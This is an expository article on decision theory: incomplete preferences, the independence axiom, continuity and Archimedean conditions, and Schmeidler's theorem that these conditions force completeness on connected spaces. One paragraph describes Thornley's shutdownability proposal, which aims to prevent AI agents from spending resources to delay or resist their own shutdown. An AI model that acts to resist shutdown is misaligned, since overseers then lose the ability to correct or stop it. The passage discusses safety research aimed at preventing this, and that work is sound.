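# When continuity and independence axioms force preferences to be complete

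## Preferences with gaps, lotteries and the independence axiom

Decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices ought to fit its beliefs and desires, usually assumes that the agent can compare any two options. The name for this assumption is completeness, and many economists and philosophers doubt it. A family of theorems makes it harder to give up than it looks. The economist David Schmeidler proved the oldest of them in 1971, and Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, carried it over to lotteries, that is, to options whose outcome depends on chance. In plain words: suppose the agent's preferences are transitive, suppose it prefers at least one thing to another, and suppose two continuity conditions hold, which limit how abruptly a preference may change when the options change a little. Then there is no pair of options that the agent cannot compare. (For lotteries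 Dubra also assumes the independence axiom, explained below.)

The result is surprising because the continuity conditions seem harmless. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) calls Schmeidler's versions "seemingly innocuous". In *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, McCarthy and Mikkola (2017) observe that most authors state such conditions without discussion or accept them as "technical assumptions". They suggest reading their own version of the theorem as an impossibility result.

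### Preference, indifference and gaps

One relation is enough to define everything else. Write x ≽ y when the agent holds x to be at least as good as y; this is weak preference. Any two options x and y then stand in one of four ways:

- x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. The agent strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y.
- y ≽ x holds and x ≽ y does not, so that y ≻ x.
- Both hold. The agent is indifferent, written x ~ y.
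- Neither holds. The two options form a preference gap.

Completeness is the axiom that no pair of options forms a gap. A weak preference is a preorder if it is transitive (x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z) and every option is at least as good as itself. It is nontrivial if at least one option is strictly better than another. The theorems require nontriviality. McCarthy and Mikkola give the example of an agent that holds each option to be as good as itself but has a gap between any two different options. This agent meets the continuity conditions, because they restrict only agents that strictly prefer something.

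How plausible gaps are depends on whether ≽ represents an agent's judgements or its behaviour. If an agent prefers whatever it would pick, and it must pick something, then its preferences are automatically complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and an agent may lack a judgement. The entry's example is a choice between teaching two more people to read and letting two more people live to sixty. A behavioural definition can also allow gaps. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, counts an agent as preferring X to Y when it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference when it would choose between them at random.

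### The sweetening test

An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent between them or may have a gap, and a single choice does not reveal which. The usual test is to improve one option slightly, or "sweeten" it, and see whether the agent now prefers it. Thornley's earlier post *The Shutdown Problem* gives a simple example of indifference, with two envelopes that each contain three dollar bills. Adding a fourth bill to either envelope makes you prefer that one.

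The same holds beyond this example. Suppose x ~ y, and let y⁺ be anything strictly better than y. Then y⁺ ≽ y and y ≽ x, so y⁺ ≽ x by transitivity. If x ≽ y⁺ also held, then y ≽ x and x ≽ y⁺ would give y ≽ y⁺, contradicting y⁺ ≻ y. So y⁺ ≻ x, however small the improvement.

A gap between two options can remain when one of them is sweetened, meaning slightly improved. In Thornley's example, someone prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. If that person were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes attitudes of this kind as insensitive to mild sweetening, and adds that they can be turbulent, a state of "tortured ambivalence".

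The sweetening has to be mild, because a large change can settle the choice even when the pair is a gap. Thornley concedes that raisins in the mint would be enough to decide for the pistachio. The test therefore works in only one direction. If a lack of preference survives some sweetening, the pair is a gap, but if it doesn't survive, the sweetening may have been too large. For example, a person torn between careers as an accountant and as a clown would presumably choose to be a clown for ten million dollars a year, but that hardly proves indifference at ordinary salaries.

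No single utility function can represent the ice cream case if a higher number means "preferred" and equal numbers mean "neither is preferred". Pistachio would need the same number as both mint and mint with chips, but mint and mint with chips need different numbers. Several utility functions used together can represent the case, and the running example below uses this approach.

### Lotteries and independence

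A lottery assigns a nonnegative probability to each prize in a fixed, finite list, and the probabilities add up to 1. A prize received for certain is also a lottery. Given lotteries p and r and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1−α)r is the lottery that gives p with probability α and r with probability 1−α. The probability of each prize in the mixture is α times its probability in p plus (1−α) times its probability in r.

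The independence axiom concerns what happens when the same third lottery dilutes two others in the same proportion:

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r, for every r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the prizes are coffee, tea and cocoa. Let p be cocoa for certain, q a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and r tea for certain. Mixing p and r with weight α = 0.4 on p gives a 40% chance of cocoa and a 60% chance of tea. Mixing q and r with the same weight on q gives a 30% chance of coffee and a 70% chance of tea. Independence requires that an agent hold p at least as good as q if and only if it holds the first mixture at least as good as the second. The rationale is that both mixtures give the agent a 60% chance of getting tea from r, so its choice matters only in the other 40% of cases, where it is choosing between p and q.

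In the independence axiom, mixing means mixing chances. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that few people would satisfy the axiom if it meant mixing coffee, milk and sugar in a cup, because the ingredients change each other's taste. A lottery yields only one of its prizes, so there is less reason for one prize to affect the value of another.

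Some people still find reason to violate the independence axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a well-known problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, using a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, many of the same people then prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400. The change affected only what the two options had in common, so the switch violates independence. There is an old dispute over whether this counts against the people or against the axiom.

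For an agent with gaps, the "only if" half of the axiom matters as much as the "if" half. Textbooks often state only that a preference survives when both options are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. This would allow a gap to close once the mixtures contain enough of the third option. Under the two-way version, p and q form a gap exactly when their mixtures do, so gaps occur between almost identical lotteries as well as between options as different as two careers.

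### Five options and two unanimity rules

The following example recurs throughout. There are five options and two utility functions, u and v, and each option has a pair of scores (u, v):

A = (1, 1), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 0), D = (0, −1), E = (0, 1).

A lottery over the five has two scores, the expected values of u and v. We can think of u and v as the judgments of two partners who have to decide together, or as two tastes between which a single person is unsure. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions both readings. There are two natural ways to turn the scores into a preference.

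Under the **weak unanimity rule**, x ≽ y when x scores at least as high as y on both utilities. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok derive this rule from axioms in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), usually with more than two utilities and sometimes with infinitely many. Under the **strict unanimity rule**, x ≻ y only when x scores strictly higher than y on both utilities, and x ~ y only when all their scores are equal. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (2012), Evren uses the corresponding requirement that every utility function in the set respect every strict preference. The weak rule does not require this, because it makes A better than B even though u gives them the same score.

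| Pairs | How the scores compare | Weak rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, A and D, B and D | one option higher on both | preference | preference |
| A and B, A and E, B and C, C and D, E and C, E and D | one option higher on one utility, tied on the other | preference | gap |
| B and E | each option higher on one | gap | gap |

So the weak rule leaves one gap among the ten pairs, and the strict rule leaves seven. How each rule treats ties determines which continuity condition it satisfies.

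B and E form a gap under both rules, since B is ahead by 1 on u and behind by 1 on v. Sweetening B with a 10% chance of A gives the lottery 0.9B + 0.1A, which scores 0.9·1 + 0.1·1 = 1 on u and 0.9·0 + 0.1·1 = 0.1 on v. Under the weak rule, this lottery is strictly better than B, but it still forms a gap with E, which scores 1 on v. With probability α of A, the lottery scores (1, α), so it matches E on v only at α = 1, when it is simply A. Making E worse closes the gap sooner. Under the weak rule, mixing E with a 40% chance of D gives (0, 0.2), which still forms a gap with B, but a 50% chance gives (0, 0), which is worse than B.

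Under the strict rule, 0.9B + 0.1A does not count as a sweetening of B, because the two tie on u and so form a gap. The test therefore needs a different pair, such as C and 0.9C + 0.1A. This lottery scores (0.1, 0.1), strictly better than C on both utilities, and both C and the lottery form gaps with E.

By contrast, under both rules the agent is indifferent between C and a coin toss between D and E, because both options score (0, 0). Under both rules, the agent also prefers a lottery with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C to the coin toss.

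Both rules satisfy independence. Expected scores are averages, so r contributes equally to the u-scores of αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r, and the difference between those scores is α times the difference in u between p and q. The same holds for v. Since α is positive, multiplying by it never changes which option is ahead on a score or whether they tie. For example, mixing B and E with a 99% chance of C shrinks their scores to (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), but the gap in preference between them remains.

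### Why anyone wants gaps

Doubts about completeness are as old as modern expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded it in the 1940s, called it "very dubious" whether this idealisation was appropriate. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory that does without it. Aumann thought all the axioms were inaccurate descriptions of real people, but found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", in words that McCarthy and colleagues quote. Some choices are so hypothetical that the agent will never face them, and others are too complex to judge honestly. Aumann also imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery when those odds are reversed, but declines to name the exact odds at which the two are equally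 good. It is hard to see what this person has done wrong. Many philosophers would add that rationality governs the judgements an agent makes but does not require it to make one about everything.

Thornley has a more practical reason for wanting gaps. He proposes to train artificial agents to have a gap between any two possible "lives" of different lengths, so that they will not use resources to delay or hasten their own shutdown. Indifference would not be enough, because by the argument about x, y and y⁺, even a slight improvement to the longer life would make an indifferent agent prefer it and so give the agent a motive to resist shutdown.

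## What continuity means when some options cannot be compared

Continuity, the idea that preferences should not change abruptly, can be stated in many ways. Uyanik and Khan (2021) compare seven versions in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* and remark that there is "no standard continuity assumption". The choice of version matters a great deal when an agent cannot compare some options, but it hardly matters when the agent has complete preferences over lotteries and satisfies independence, because all seven versions are then equivalent.

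### Open and closed sets

The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form an open set, because from any of them you can move some distance in either direction without leaving the set. From 0.999, for example, you can move by 0.0005. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, form a closed set, because no sequence of its members converges to a number outside it. The sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converges to 1, which belongs to the closed set but not to the open one.

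A set is open if every member has some room around it that lies wholly inside the set. It is closed if it contains every point that its members approach. A set is closed exactly when its complement (everything outside it) is open. But a set that is not open need not be closed. For example, the set of numbers from 0 to 1, including 0 but not 1, is neither open nor closed. A set can also be both, as the whole number line is.

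A set is open if, for each point in it, the set also contains every point of the space that is close enough to that one. Points outside the space don't matter. If the options are lotteries, an open set can therefore include a lottery that gives a prize for certain, even though the prize's probability cannot rise above 1.

### Two conditions that completeness makes one

Two natural continuity conditions use these notions.

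- **The closed condition:** for every option x, the options at least as good as x form a closed set, and so do the options at most as good as x.
- **The open condition:** for every option x, the options strictly better than x form an open set, and so do the options strictly worse than x.

Under the closed condition, if y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are all at least as good as x, and they approach y, then y is at least as good as x. Under the open condition, if y is strictly better than x, then every option close enough to y is also strictly better than x.

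When preferences are complete, the options that are not at least as good as x are exactly those strictly worse than x. The set of options at least as good as x is therefore closed exactly when the set of options strictly worse than x is open. The same holds for the options at most as good as x and those strictly better than x. So requiring the "at least as good" and "at most as good" sets to be closed is equivalent to requiring the "strictly better" and "strictly worse" sets to be open.

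This argument fails when some options cannot be compared. The complement of "at least as good as x" then contains both the options strictly worse than x and those that cannot be compared with x. The closed condition still makes this complement open, but the strictly worse options need not form an open set, because one of them may have options arbitrarily close to it that cannot be compared with x. In the other direction, the open condition makes the complement of "strictly worse than x" closed, but that complement includes both the options at least as good as x and those that cannot be compared with x.

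The two unanimity rules show both possibilities. We can draw each option as a point on a plane, with its u-score on the horizontal axis and its v-score on the vertical axis, and place x at (0, 0). Under the weak unanimity rule, the options at least as good as x form a closed set, the upper right quarter of the plane including its edges. The strictly better options are the same quarter without the corner point. They don't form an open set, because (1, 0) is strictly better than x but points just below it, such as (1, −0.001), cannot be compared with x. Under the strict unanimity rule, the strictly better options form an open set, the quarter without its edges. The options at least as good as x also include x itself, and they don't form a closed set, because they get arbitrarily close to points on the missing edges.

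The difference is easy to overlook. Bosi and Zuanon published a theorem without the open condition in 2020, and Uyanik and Khan use the weak unanimity ordering of the plane as a counterexample to it.

### Continuity for lotteries

The closed and open conditions require a definition of which options are close to each other. To avoid needing one, the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor stated continuity in terms of mixtures in 1953, as Denti (2015) explains in *Expected Utility*. Their version only needs closeness between probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1.

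**Mixture continuity** is the lottery version of the closed condition:

if αx + (1−α)y ≽ z for every α above 0 and up to 1, then y ≽ z.

In Herstein and Milnor's own wording, the values of α for which αx + (1−α)y ≽ z form a closed set. McCarthy and Mikkola note that the two wordings are equivalent for preorders that satisfy independence. This is because if two mixtures of x and y are at least as good as z, independence and transitivity make every mixture between them at least as good as z too. The suitable values of α therefore form an interval, which can fail to be closed only if it is missing an endpoint.

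Mixture continuity as stated concerns options at least as good as z, but under independence it also covers options at most as good as z. Suppose z ≽ αx + (1−α)y for every α above 0. By independence, the preference still holds after we mix both sides half and half with αy + (1−α)x, which gives ½z + ½(αy + (1−α)x) ≽ ½x + ½y. The right side no longer depends on α, so as α shrinks to 0, mixture continuity gives ½z + ½x ≽ ½x + ½y. Independence then lets us remove the shared ½x, so z ≽ y.

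The **standard Archimedean condition** is a lottery version of the open condition, restricted to three options in order of preference:

if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then (1−ε)x + εz ≻ y for some ε strictly between 0 and 1.

So z cannot be so bad that any chance of it, however small, cancels the advantage of x over y. Uyanik and Khan quote a defence of this condition by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In his example, x is one cent, y is nothing and z is death, so the condition requires the agent to accept some chance of death for the sake of a cent. Arrow granted that this "may sound outrageous at first blush", but pointed out that the chance may be one in ten billion. He added that hardly anyone would object if the prize were a billion dollars, and that there is no sharp break between a cent and a billion dollars.

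The **strong Archimedean condition** drops the requirement that z be worse than y:

if x ≻ y, then for any z whatever, (1−ε)x + εz ≻ y for some ε strictly between 0 and 1.

If independence holds and one value of ε works, every smaller value works too, because the mixture with the smaller chance of z is itself a mixture of x and the original mixture, both of which are better than y.

The addition matters only when z forms a gap with y. If z is at least as good as y, independence already makes the mixture better than y, and if z is worse than y, the standard condition applies. An agent can satisfy the standard condition and still violate the strong one. For example, suppose an agent compares two of the five options, or lotteries over them, only when their v-scores are equal, and then ranks them by u-score. It prefers B = (1, 0) to C = (0, 0), but adding any chance of D = (0, −1) to B changes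 the v-score and creates a gap with C. This violates the strong condition. The standard condition holds because three options in order of preference must all have the same v-score, and so must their mixtures.

### One name for several conditions

Authors use the word "Archimedean" for different conditions, which can easily mislead a reader comparing their theorems. Dubra uses it for the strong condition, as do Uyanik and Khan, who mention that theirs is slightly stronger than the usual one. McCarthy and Mikkola use it for the standard condition and treat the strong one as a modest strengthening.

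Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, define a third version, which they call "Archimedean". Given x ≻ y, it requires (1−ε)x + εz ≻ y for some ε only when z forms a gap with y. It also requires x ≻ (1−δ)y + δw for some δ when w forms a gap with x. The condition thus covers exactly the cases that the standard condition leaves out, and an agent with no gaps satisfies it trivially. They call the version for any third option "strongly Archimedean". They prove, without using independence, that their two conditions are equivalent when mixture continuity holds, given only that an option indifferent to another can replace it in any strict preference.

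The choice of continuity condition can determine whether a theorem is true. In 1964 Aumann published a correction to his article on utility without completeness, because one of its theorems was false under the "archimidean" assumption (his spelling) he had used. The theorem is true under either of two stronger conditions from the same article, or if finitely many linear functions define the preferences. According to McCarthy and Mikkola, Aumann's original assumption is strictly weaker than both mixture continuity and the standard Archimedean condition.

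### Testing the two unanimity rules

The five options have scores A = (1, 1), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 0), D = (0, −1) and E = (0, 1).

Under the weak unanimity rule, B is better than C and C is better than D. Replace B with a lottery that has a small chance ε of D:

(1−ε)B + εD = (1−ε, −ε).

This lottery is ahead of C on u and behind it on v, so the two cannot be compared. Even if the chance of D is only one in a million, the lottery's scores are 0.999999 and −0.000001. No ε between 0 and 1 makes the lottery better than C, so even the standard Archimedean condition fails. If u and v are the judgements of two partners, the second is indifferent between B and C, so any chance of D makes that partner prefer C, and the partners no longer agree that the lottery is better. The preference for A over C survives a small chance of D because A is better by 1 on both scores, and (1−ε)A + εD = (1−ε, 1−2ε)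 remains better than C for any ε below one half.

Mixture continuity holds under the weak rule. Suppose every mixture of x and y with a positive chance of x scores at least as high as z on u. As the chance of x shrinks to zero, the mixture's u-score approaches u(y). Since that score never falls below u(z), its limit u(y) cannot be below u(z) either. The same argument applies to v and to any number of further utility functions, even infinitely many.

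Under the strict unanimity rule the results are reversed. Take B with a small chance of A:

εA + (1−ε)B = (1, ε).

This is better than C for every ε above 0, since it is ahead on both scores. B itself ties with C on v, so B and C form a gap. Every mixture with some chance of A is at least as good as C, but B is not, and mixture continuity fails. (It could be rescued by a definition of weak preference that counts B as at least as good as C.)

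The strong Archimedean condition holds under the strict rule. If x ≻ y, then x scores higher than y on both u and v, so x mixed with a small enough chance of any z still scores higher than y on both. For example, C and D form a gap because they tie on u, so the standard condition does not apply to A, C and D. The strong condition does apply, and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of D scores (0.6, 0.2), which is still better than C.

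This argument depends on a smallest margin, which exists when there are finitely many utility functions but may not exist when there are infinitely many. Suppose that for every positive whole number n there is a utility function that gives x a score of 1/n, y a score of 0 and z a score of −1. Every function scores x above y. But if z replaces x with probability ε, the nth function gives the mixture a higher score than y only if ε is below 1/(n+1), and no positive ε is small enough for every n. Evren avoids the problem by using a compact set of utility functions, which with finitely many prizes means a closed and bounded one. In this example, a closed set would also have to contain the limiting function, which gives x and y the same score, so x would not be strictly better than y.

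So each rule violates one kind of continuity to satisfy the other. Galaabaatar and colleagues call preferences with gaps "fragile" when they behave like the weak rule and "flimsy" when they behave like the strict one.

### What completeness and independence each contribute

When preferences are complete and satisfy independence, mixture continuity and both Archimedean conditions are equivalent. Dubra credits Aumann with first claiming that mixture continuity and the strong condition are equivalent in this setting, and calls the claim trivial. The proof is short and shows where the argument can fail if preferences are incomplete.

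If preferences are complete, mixture continuity and the strong Archimedean condition imply each other. First assume mixture continuity, and suppose that x ≻ y but no mixture (1−ε)x + εz is better than y. By completeness, y is at least as good as every such mixture. As ε shrinks to 0, mixture continuity gives y ≽ x, which contradicts x ≻ y. For the converse, assume the strong Archimedean condition, and suppose that every mixture of x and y with some chance of x is at least as good as z, but y is not. By completeness, z ≻ y. Then a mixture with a small enough chance of x in place of y must also be worse than z, a contradiction. Both proofs use completeness to infer a preference in one direction from the absence of a preference in the other. This inference can fail when preferences are incomplete, because an agent may have neither preference.

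Independence also plays a part. *Archimedean and continuity* (Karni 2007) shows that local mixture dominance, a property weaker than independence, is enough to derive mixture continuity from completeness and the Archimedean condition. Some such property is necessary, as an example from Galaabaatar and colleagues shows. Suppose there are two prizes, so that a lottery amounts to a probability of winning the first one. An agent is indifferent among all rational probabilities (fractions of whole numbers) and among all irrational ones, but prefers any rational probability to any irrational one. These preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy the strong Archimedean condition, because there are rational and irrational numbers arbitrarily close to any number. But the lotteries at least as good as a 50% chance are those with rational probabilities, which do not form a closed set,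 so mixture continuity fails in Herstein and Milnor's wording. It still holds in the simpler wording, so the two wordings are not equivalent without independence. The simpler wording holds because every interval contains irrational numbers, so the mixtures of two different lotteries are never all at least as good as a 50% chance.

Independence also connects the lottery conditions to the closed and open conditions on a general space. Mixtures of two options lie on a straight line, so mixture continuity restricts only what happens along straight lines. Uyanik and Khan illustrate the danger with a function that Genocchi and Peano published in 1884:

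f(a, b) = 2ab² / (a² + b⁴), with f(0, 0) = 0.

Along every straight line through (0, 0), the value of f approaches 0 as the point approaches (0, 0). Along the curve a = b², f equals 1 everywhere except at (0, 0). An agent that ranks points of the plane by f has complete and mixture-continuous preferences. But the other points on the curve, such as (0.01, 0.1) and (0.0001, 0.01), are all as good as (1, 1), and they approach (0, 0), which is worse.

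Independence excludes such cases when there are finitely many prizes. Dubra proves that mixture continuity then implies the closed condition, and that the strong Archimedean condition implies the open one. The first result holds mainly because independence makes the set of lotteries at least as good as x convex, so it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. Any point on the boundary of such a set lies at the end of a straight line through its interior, so checking along straight lines is enough to show that the set is closed.

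### Closed sections and a closed graph

The closed condition, also called closed sections, holds x fixed and lets the other option vary. A stronger condition, called a closed graph, lets both vary. It requires that x ≽ y whenever xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n, the xₙ approach x and the yₙ approach y. Gerasimou (2013), in *On continuity of incomplete preferences*, shows that closed sections, a closed graph and their two open counterparts are all equivalent when preferences are complete. When some options cannot be compared, the graph conditions are stronger than the corresponding section conditions.

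Gerasimou (2015), in *(Hemi)Continuity of Additive Preference Preorders*, gives an example with lotteries over three prizes. Call two lotteries mirror images if swapping the probabilities of the first and third prizes turns one into the other. An agent prefers a lottery to its mirror image whenever the lottery's chance of the third prize is above two thirds, and makes no other comparisons between different lotteries. For any fixed lottery, the set of lotteries at least as good as it and the set of lotteries it is at least as good as are called sections. Each section is closed because it contains at most two lotteries, the fixed one and its mirror image. Now hold the chance of the second prize at one sixth and let the chance of the third fall towards two thirds. The agent prefers each lottery along the way to its mirror image, but cannot compare the two at exactly two thirds. The graph of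 the preference, which is the set of all pairs whose first lottery is at least as good as the second, is therefore not closed, even though every section is.

The example works only because it violates independence. Gerasimou proves that closed sections and a closed graph are equivalent for preorders on a normed vector space (one in which every vector has a length), provided the preorder is additive, meaning that adding the same vector to two options preserves any weak preference between them. Additivity turns xₙ ≽ yₙ into xₙ − yₙ ≽ 0, so only one side varies. For lotteries over finitely many prizes, independence has the same effect, because whether p ≽ q then depends only on the differences between their probabilities. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok assumed a weaker form of independence in 2004 and needed a stronger form of continuity. Their continuity axiom requires the set of α for which αp +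 (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)s to be closed, so both sides vary with α.

A preference with a closed graph can still have gaps. The weak unanimity rule has a closed graph, because "at least as high on both scores" survives when both options approach a limit, but B and E still form a gap under it. The rule fails the open condition, and strengthening the closed condition, which it already satisfies, cannot fix that.

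## Schmeidler's theorem on connected spaces

Both unanimity rules fail to compare some pairs of options, and each violates one of the two continuity conditions. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that on a large class of spaces, an agent that meets both conditions and strictly prefers at least one option to another can compare every pair of options.

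### Spaces in one piece

The theorem concerns connected spaces. A space is connected if it cannot be split into two nonempty open parts with no option in common. An interval of numbers, a square, the whole plane and the set of lotteries over a finite list of prizes are all connected. The numbers from 0 to 1 together with the numbers from 2 to 3 form a space that is not connected. Each interval is open in that space because the numbers between 1 and 2 lie outside it. The options A to E, without the lotteries over them, are not connected either, since with the ordinary notion of distance each option is an open part by itself.

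The proof uses the fact that, in a connected space, a nonempty set that is both open and closed must contain every option. The complement of such a set is also open, so if the complement were nonempty, the two sets would split the space into two nonempty open parts, which connectedness rules out.

Let ≽ be a nontrivial preorder on a connected space. Schmeidler proved that ≽ is complete if, for every option x, the set of options at least as good as x and the set of options at most as good as x are closed, and the set of options strictly better than x and the set of options strictly worse than x are open.

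### The proof

In *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, Giarlotta and Watson separate two steps in Schmeidler's argument. Each step shows that a set defined by strict preferences can also be defined by weak preferences, so the set is both open and closed.

For the first step, suppose x ≻ y, and consider all options z such that z ≻ y or x ≻ z. Replacing ≻ with ≽ in this description adds no new options:

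- If z ≽ y but not z ≻ y, then z ~ y. Since x ≻ y, it follows that x ≻ z.
- If x ≽ z but not x ≻ z, then z ~ x. Since x ≻ y, it follows that z ≻ y.

The set is open because the strict description makes it a union of two open sets, and closed because the weak description makes it a union of two closed sets. It contains x, so it is not empty, and in a connected space a nonempty set that is both open and closed must contain everything. So whenever x ≻ y, every option is better than y or worse than x.

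This conclusion is already strong, because it means that if an agent prefers tea to water, then each of its other options, even one unrelated to drinks, is better than water or worse than tea.

For the second step, suppose that v and w form a gap. By nontriviality, there is some pair x ≻ y, and by the first step v is better than y or worse than x. Take the case v ≻ y. By the first step again, w is better than y or worse than v. It cannot be worse than v, because the two form a gap, so both v and w are better than y.

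The options z that are worse than both v and w are again exactly those with v ≽ z and w ≽ z. If v ≽ z and w ≽ z but not v ≻ z, then z ≽ v, so w ≽ z ≽ v gives w ≽ v, which contradicts the gap. The same reasoning works with v and w exchanged. The set of these options is therefore both open and closed. It contains y, so it must contain every option because the space is connected. But it does not contain v, which is not worse than itself, so there is no gap.

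In the remaining case, x ≻ v, the argument is the same with the preferences reversed. Both v and w are then worse than x, and the set of options better than both leads to the same contradiction.

The second step shows that if v and w were incomparable, no option could be worse than both or better than both. The first step rules this out if the agent has any strict preference. Neither step uses probabilities or the independence axiom, so the theorem applies to baskets of goods or places on a map as well as to lotteries.

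### Removing the hypotheses one at a time

Without nontriviality, the theorem fails for an agent that cannot compare any two different options. If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the set of numbers at least as good as x contains only x, so it is closed, and the set of strictly better numbers is empty, so it is open. A trivial preference can also include some indifference. In an example from *Connected Incomplete Preferences*, the options are the numbers from −1 to 1, and the agent is indifferent between the endpoints but cannot compare any other pair of different numbers.

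Without connectedness, an agent can rank numbers by size within the interval from 0 to 1 and within the interval from 2 to 3, but make no comparisons between the two intervals. The options strictly better than 0.5 are the numbers above 0.5 up to and including 1, which form an open set because the space contains nothing just above 1. The other sections also have the required properties, so both continuity conditions hold. Starting from 1 ≻ 0, the first step of the proof still produces a set that is both open and closed, but that set is the first interval rather than the whole space. As a corollary of a more general result, Giarlotta and Watson show that a preorder meeting both conditions is either trivial or complete on each connected piece of its space.

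The unanimity rules show what can happen without one of the continuity conditions. Let the options be all points of the square where u and v each range from −1 to 1. This square includes the five options A to E.

Under the weak rule, B = (1, 0) is better than C = (0, 0). The options at least as good as C fill the upper right quarter of the square, and the options at most as good as B fill the lower half. Their union is closed and leaves out the inside of the upper left quarter. It is not open, because it contains (−0.5, 0) but not the points just above it, such as (−0.5, 0.001), so the first step fails. The point (−0.5, 0.5) lies outside the union and is incomparable to both B and C.

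Under the strict rule, A = (1, 1) is better than C. The options better than C or worse than A form an open set. This set contains (0.9, 0), (0.99, 0) and (0.999, 0), because A scores higher than each of them on both u and v. These points approach B, which is outside the set because it ties with A on u and with C on v, and so is neither worse than A nor better than C. The set is therefore not closed, and the first step fails again.

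Transitivity is necessary too, and transitivity of strict preference alone is not enough. Suppose the options are all the numbers on the line, and an agent treats two different numbers as follows:

- If they differ by more than 2, it prefers the larger.
- If they differ by at least 1 and at most 2, it is indifferent.
- If they differ by less than 1, it cannot compare them.

This agent meets both continuity conditions and its strict preferences are transitive, but it has gaps, for example between 0 and 0.5. Its indifference is not transitive, since it is indifferent between 0 and 1.5 and between 1.5 and 0.5, but not between 0 and 0.5.

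The proof uses only two consequences of transitivity: indifference is transitive, and a strict preference still holds when either option is replaced by one indifferent to it (semi-transitivity). Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, show that these two properties suffice for the theorem and that full transitivity then follows along with completeness.

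### Eilenberg, Sonnenschein and Sen

Mathematicians and economists had already found a link in the opposite direction in this setting, from completeness to transitivity, though Schmeidler did not mention this in his note. In 1941 the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg proved that if an agent is never indifferent between two different options, has complete preferences on a connected space, and meets the continuity conditions, then its preferences are transitive.

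The first step of the proof above gives a quick derivation of transitivity for an agent that is never indifferent between different options. For such an agent, z ~ y means that z and y are the same option, so the first step holds without assuming transitivity. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z. Applying the first step to y ≻ z shows that x is better than z or worse than y. Since x ≻ y, x is not worse than y, so x ≻ z. *On an Extension of a Theorem of Eilenberg* (Khan and Uyanık, 2019) presents this derivation alongside Eilenberg's own.

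As a result, a few choices can reveal a discontinuity. Suppose an agent can have any nonnegative amount of something, is never indifferent between two different amounts, and prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 0 to 2. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent must violate one of the continuity conditions somewhere, because otherwise its preferences would be transitive. This is true even though none of the three preferences looks like a sudden change.

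Eilenberg also showed that a connected space with at least two options allows a complete, transitive and continuous preference without any indifference exactly when the pairs (x, y) of different options fall into separate pieces. An interval allows such a preference because its pairs fall into two pieces, those with x above y and those with x below y, and x and y cannot switch order without meeting. On a square, x and y can trade places by moving around each other, so the pairs form a single piece and no such preference exists. Therefore, an agent that meets both continuity conditions on the square, and strictly prefers at least one option to another, must be indifferent between at least two different points.

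A theorem that rules out indifference is of limited use to economists, since a consumer is usually indifferent among many baskets of goods. Sonnenschein (1965), in *The Relationship Between Transitive Preference and the Structure of the Choice Space*, allowed indifference and showed that complete and continuous preferences on a connected space are transitive if they are semi-transitive. He also gave conditions under which transitive indifference is enough for transitivity. One is that the options indifferent to any given option form a connected set.

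To see why that condition helps, suppose x ≻ y and y ~ z. No option indifferent to y is indifferent to x, because then y would be indifferent to x as well. So with complete preferences, the set of options indifferent to y divides into those worse than x and those better than x. Both parts are open within this set, and because the set is connected, one part must be empty. The worse part contains y, so the better part is empty and z is also worse than x.

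In 1969, Amartya Sen examined transitivity without assuming continuity. He split it into four requirements, according to whether each of the two preferences in a chain is strict or an indifference. If preferences are complete, transitive strict preference and any one of the other three requirements together imply full transitivity. Khan and Uyanık show that this fails when preferences may be incomplete, because then none of the four requirements follows from the other three. On a connected space, however, semi-transitivity implies that strict preference is transitive if preferences are continuous, an implication that completeness alone does not guarantee.

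These results imply that economists often assumed completeness when their other assumptions already guaranteed it. In 1954 Gérard Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences on certain connected spaces have a continuous utility function. Khan and Uyanık point out that completeness is redundant in that theorem, apart from the trivial case, and likewise in standard proofs that competitive markets have an equilibrium. In 1969 Schmeidler had published a theorem on equilibrium in markets whose traders have incomplete preferences. Under the continuity conditions of his 1971 note, those traders' preferences would have been complete, and an earlier theorem of Aumann's would have covered them.

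### Do only connected spaces force completeness?

Khan and Uyanık prove a converse to Schmeidler's theorem. A space is connected if every nontrivial, transitive preference on it that meets both continuity conditions is complete.

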